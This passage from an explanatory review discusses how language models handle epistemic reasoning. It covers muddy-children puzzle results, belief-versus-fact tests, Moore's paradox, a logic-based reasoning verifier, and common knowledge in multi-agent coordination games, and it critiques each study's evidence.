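Each model answered 1,400 puzzles. The question always came in the first round in which the model's character could know the answer, so "I don't know" was always wrong. The table shows macro-F1 scores, which average a model's performance on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would give about 0.49 on the puzzles with partial views.

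| Model | Full view, known stories | Full view, new stories | Partial view, known stories | Partial view, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made little difference when everyone had a full view, so these models had not simply memorised the text of the old puzzles. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a familiar type of problem and apply its usual solution. The drop with partial views is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because those puzzles also require more bookkeeping, and a model that reasoned properly could lose track. GPT-5 provides better evidence, since it did worse on partial-view puzzles when the story was well known, as if the story had led it to the wrong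 method.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing gives 50%, and Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The researchers asked the models to answer first and explain afterwards, and counted only the first line. A model that did not reason before replying therefore had to guess, which probably explains these scores. We can learn little from them about what Opus 4.6 can work out when it has room to reason. The test also did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it does not establish a limit on what language models can do.

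### Belief and fact

In a simpler test, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced this test and others in *Belief in the Machine*, and published a larger version in November 2025. Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, says it has 13 kinds of task. One concerns the step from "I know that X" to "X is true", which is the knowledge axiom T.

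According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the study put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Models released since GPT-4o (May 2024) were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. NDTV reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. When the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that X"), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. They could evidently separate belief from truth in Mary's case, which suggests that they were misreading the question about the user.

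Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten open-weight models 500 true and 500 false statements, with 18 expressions in place of "believe". On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones with "I believe", 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember", and 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt".

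The models' written reasoning suggests the cause. In 43% of a sample of these texts, the models mainly checked whether X was true. When they did this for false statements, they answered correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when they reasoned in some other way. The fact-checking may not have caused the mistakes, since some wordings might invite both, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For four expressions of belief, including "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false statements was 48% with the original prompt. It rose to 81% with an instruction not to check facts and fell to 37% with an instruction to check them.

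This is good evidence that much of the failure comes from answering the wrong question, since one added sentence could not have given the models an ability they lacked. It does not explain every error, because the models still got about one case in five wrong. The study also did not include any of the leading closed models, or conversations longer than one exchange.

### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942, and the axioms of belief explain part of what is wrong with them. Let p stand for "it is raining". The statement p ∧ ¬Bp is consistent, but an agent whose beliefs obey KD45 can never believe it. If she did, she would believe both p and ¬Bp. By positive introspection, she would also believe Bp, and the consistency axiom rules out believing both Bp and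 ¬Bp.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) is the first test of Moore's paradox in language models. It covers eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said a Moore sentence, an ordinary sentence ("p, but that's okay") or a contradiction ("p, but it isn't"). Nearly all the models ranked Moore sentences between the other two, as people do. Rewording the Moore sentences did not make them more acceptable. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not asserting it, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points, or by 53 if the models reasoned first.

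Zheng and colleagues then asked whether these judgements came from reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations and asked the models what she would likely say in each. Separately, they gave the models her sentence and asked which situations she might be in. A listener who reasons about the speaker should include only situations in which the speaker would say it.

Most of the models were inconsistent. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it is not. When asked what she would say, most models ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when asked who might say that sentence, many of the same models included Robin in this situation. Reasoning before answering made these mismatches more common. Without reasoning, each family of models accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that its own answers about the speaker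 had ruled out. The range rose to between 27% and 58% with reasoning. Claude Haiku and the Qwen models usually mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The mismatches support this, though knowing how consistent people are when they answer both sets of questions would help. Larger proprietary models may behave differently.

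### Checking a model's reasoning with logic

If a model loses track of who believes what, one remedy is to have a logical system check its work. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) do this in *DEL-ToM*, using event models like those in epistemic planning. In one of their stories, John puts chocolate in a drawer while Mary watches, then leaves, and Mary moves the chocolate to the table. The event model contains two events, "Mary moves it" and "nothing happens". Mary knows that the first occurred, while John believes that the second did. After the update, the only world John considers possible has the chocolate in the drawer, so Mary believes that John believes it is in the drawer.

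A simulator can calculate these beliefs after every sentence of a story. Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini reason through them step by step, and used the simulator to label each step as right or wrong. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the verifier, to predict the labels. Given a new story, a small model writes up to 1,024 separate chains of reasoning, the verifier scores their steps without running the logic itself, and the system picks the answer with the highest total score.

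| Model | Average accuracy, one attempt | Average accuracy, with verifier | Four levels of belief, one attempt | Four levels of belief, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 60.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% | 81.0% | 36.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% | 34.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.1% | 84.5% | 46.0% | 65.0% |

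Taking the most common answer among many attempts did not improve accuracy, so the gains come from the verifier. They probably overstate what one could expect in practice, because the test stories in the table came from the same kind of generator as the training stories and the results use the best of four ways of combining the scores. The verifier is also larger than any of the models it helped, so it may be doing some of their reasoning. It learned from the logic rather than applying it directly, so it can still approve a wrong step.

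A different design uses logic to control what agents do while the system runs. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) describes agents in which a language model proposes actions and a "symbolic guard" checks them against a formal record of the current situation before allowing them. The guard works much like the test in a knowledge-based program, where an agent acts only if it knows a certain fact. The example is a gossip problem, in which agents exchange secrets by calling one another. The paper proves that, for a restricted set of statements, changing the agents' probabilities does not change what they know, provided the probabilities stay positive. This result concerns the logical part of the design and does not show that the language models coordinate any better. The guard can also allow or block the wrong actions if its record contains errors.

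### Do groups of models use common knowledge?

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* calls it an open question whether AI agents coordinate through common knowledge or rely on weaker kinds of group knowledge. Designers can build common knowledge into some systems. In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that are not language models work out what their teammates in a simulated world can see. Under certain assumptions, the objects that all the agents can see are common knowledge if and only if the agents can also all see each other. If their observations are noisy, they have a probabilistic version of common knowledge instead.

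In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) tested language models with a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word from a shared list of four without communicating. Each copy is given a profession. The list has one word for each profession, one loosely related to both and one related to neither. For a chef and a gardener, it might be "oven", "spade", "herb" and "money". The researchers vary which players know the other's profession, and always tell both players who knows what.

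- If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "herb".
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "spade". The gardener cannot tell which word suits the chef, and the chef knows this.
- If neither knows, the expected choice is "money".

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others made it in about 20% to 30% of games in the second condition. In the third and hardest condition, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that advice. Usually at least one player picked the word for its own profession, as if the other player could see it too.

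Two players who always chose the unrelated word would match every time without considering each other's knowledge, but Rocca and colleagues would count this as success only in the third condition. Gemini's success does not show that it uses common knowledge, because two levels of knowledge are sufficient in the second condition. It is enough for the chef to know that the gardener does not know the chef's profession, and for the gardener to know that the chef knows the gardener's. Most of the models tested could not handle even two levels reliably.

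An extended abstract in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a framework for studying how groups of AI agents might approximate common knowledge by communicating and reflecting. It cites Halpern and Moses for the claim that AI agents, unlike humans, can represent and verify common knowledge explicitly. This claim needs qualifying because, although an agent can store the formula C φ, Halpern and Moses proved that unreliable messages can never make C φ true, whether people or machines send them.

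Language models also create difficulties that Halpern and Moses's generals did not have. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents built on these models do not behave deterministically, and that the meaning of their messages can drift over several rounds even when no single message contains an obvious error. The nondeterminism does not affect the coordinated attack theorem. A model may act differently after two identical conversations because it chooses its words partly at random, but we can count those random choices as part of its local state.

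Drift, in which a message's content changes as it is passed along, is more serious. In the bit-transmission problem, the channel could lose messages but not alter them, so an acknowledgement proved that the receiver had the right bit. If one model paraphrases a plan for the next, an acknowledgement shows only that the next model received some plan. A shared transcript therefore seems safer than a chain of messages. If the system guarantees that all the agents read the same transcript at the same step, its wording is common knowledge among them, though they may still disagree about what it means.

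### Are explicit degrees of belief necessary?

Soru (2026) argues in *Semantic Bayesian World Models* that machines will need to store propositions explicitly, each with a degree of belief. He starts from the knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany". He would attach a probability to every statement and require that, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). This is condition A1 for plausibility measures, applied to probabilities. Suppose a vision system gives probability 0.9 to an object being a cup, but only 0.6 to its being a container. Every cup is a container, so these numbers violate the condition, and Soru's system would move them to the nearest values that satisfy it. If we measure distance by squared differences, both become 0.75.

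In one of Soru's examples, a security camera records someone at the gate with a box at 22:04. Suppose that the visitor is either a courier or a burglar, and that couriers are five times as likely to carry a box. If the household is expecting a parcel, a courier might be 20 times as likely as a burglar to turn up at that hour. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favor of a courier, and the probability of a burglar is about 1%. If the household cancels the order, the two might be equally likely to turn up. The odds then fall to 5 to 1, and the probability of a burglar rises to about 17%. Only one of the numbers that went into the calculation has changed, and anyone can check which. A language model has no separate place where someone could inspect or correct a belief about the parcel.

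Soru also makes a much stronger claim, that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence unless they organise knowledge in this way. He says that a language model on its own would refute this claim if its degrees of belief stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and took account of cases it had to infer. Fierro and colleagues' example of Berlin and Hamburg, and the proof steps that models write but then reject, show how models can fail this test. But these failures do not show that explicit propositions are the only remedy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou themselves note that some language models have surpassed human performance on very difficult mathematical problems despite this instability.

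There is also some evidence that models develop part of the necessary structure by themselves. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which a character has a false belief. The larger models were more sensitive to what the characters knew, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which examines how models internally separate a character's belief from reality. Other researchers had improved models' performance by giving them an explicit graph of each character's nested beliefs, and had argued that tracking such beliefs was inherently symbolic. *Belief-reality separation* finds instead that the models handle a belief about a belief by applying the same internal mechanism again.

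Soru allows that models may already contain fragments of such a framework in their weights, and thinks this would strengthen the case for building one explicitly, since people could then inspect and share it. This is a reasonable argument for explicit degrees of belief as a tool, but it implies that a machine might do without them. Halpern's definitions also allow for this. External ascription does not require an agent to represent what it knows, and an agent who satisfies Savage's postulates chooses as if she had probabilities, whether or not she calculates them.

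An explicit system would not automatically be coherent either. Checking probabilities against everything that follows from them is intractable in general, as Soru acknowledges, so a practical system would have to rely on shortcuts. Soru also proposes to take many of the probabilities from the confidence of language models that extract statements from text, and he notes that this confidence varies with the model and the wording. Unless someone corrects for that variation, the graph will start out with the same inconsistencies it was supposed to remove.
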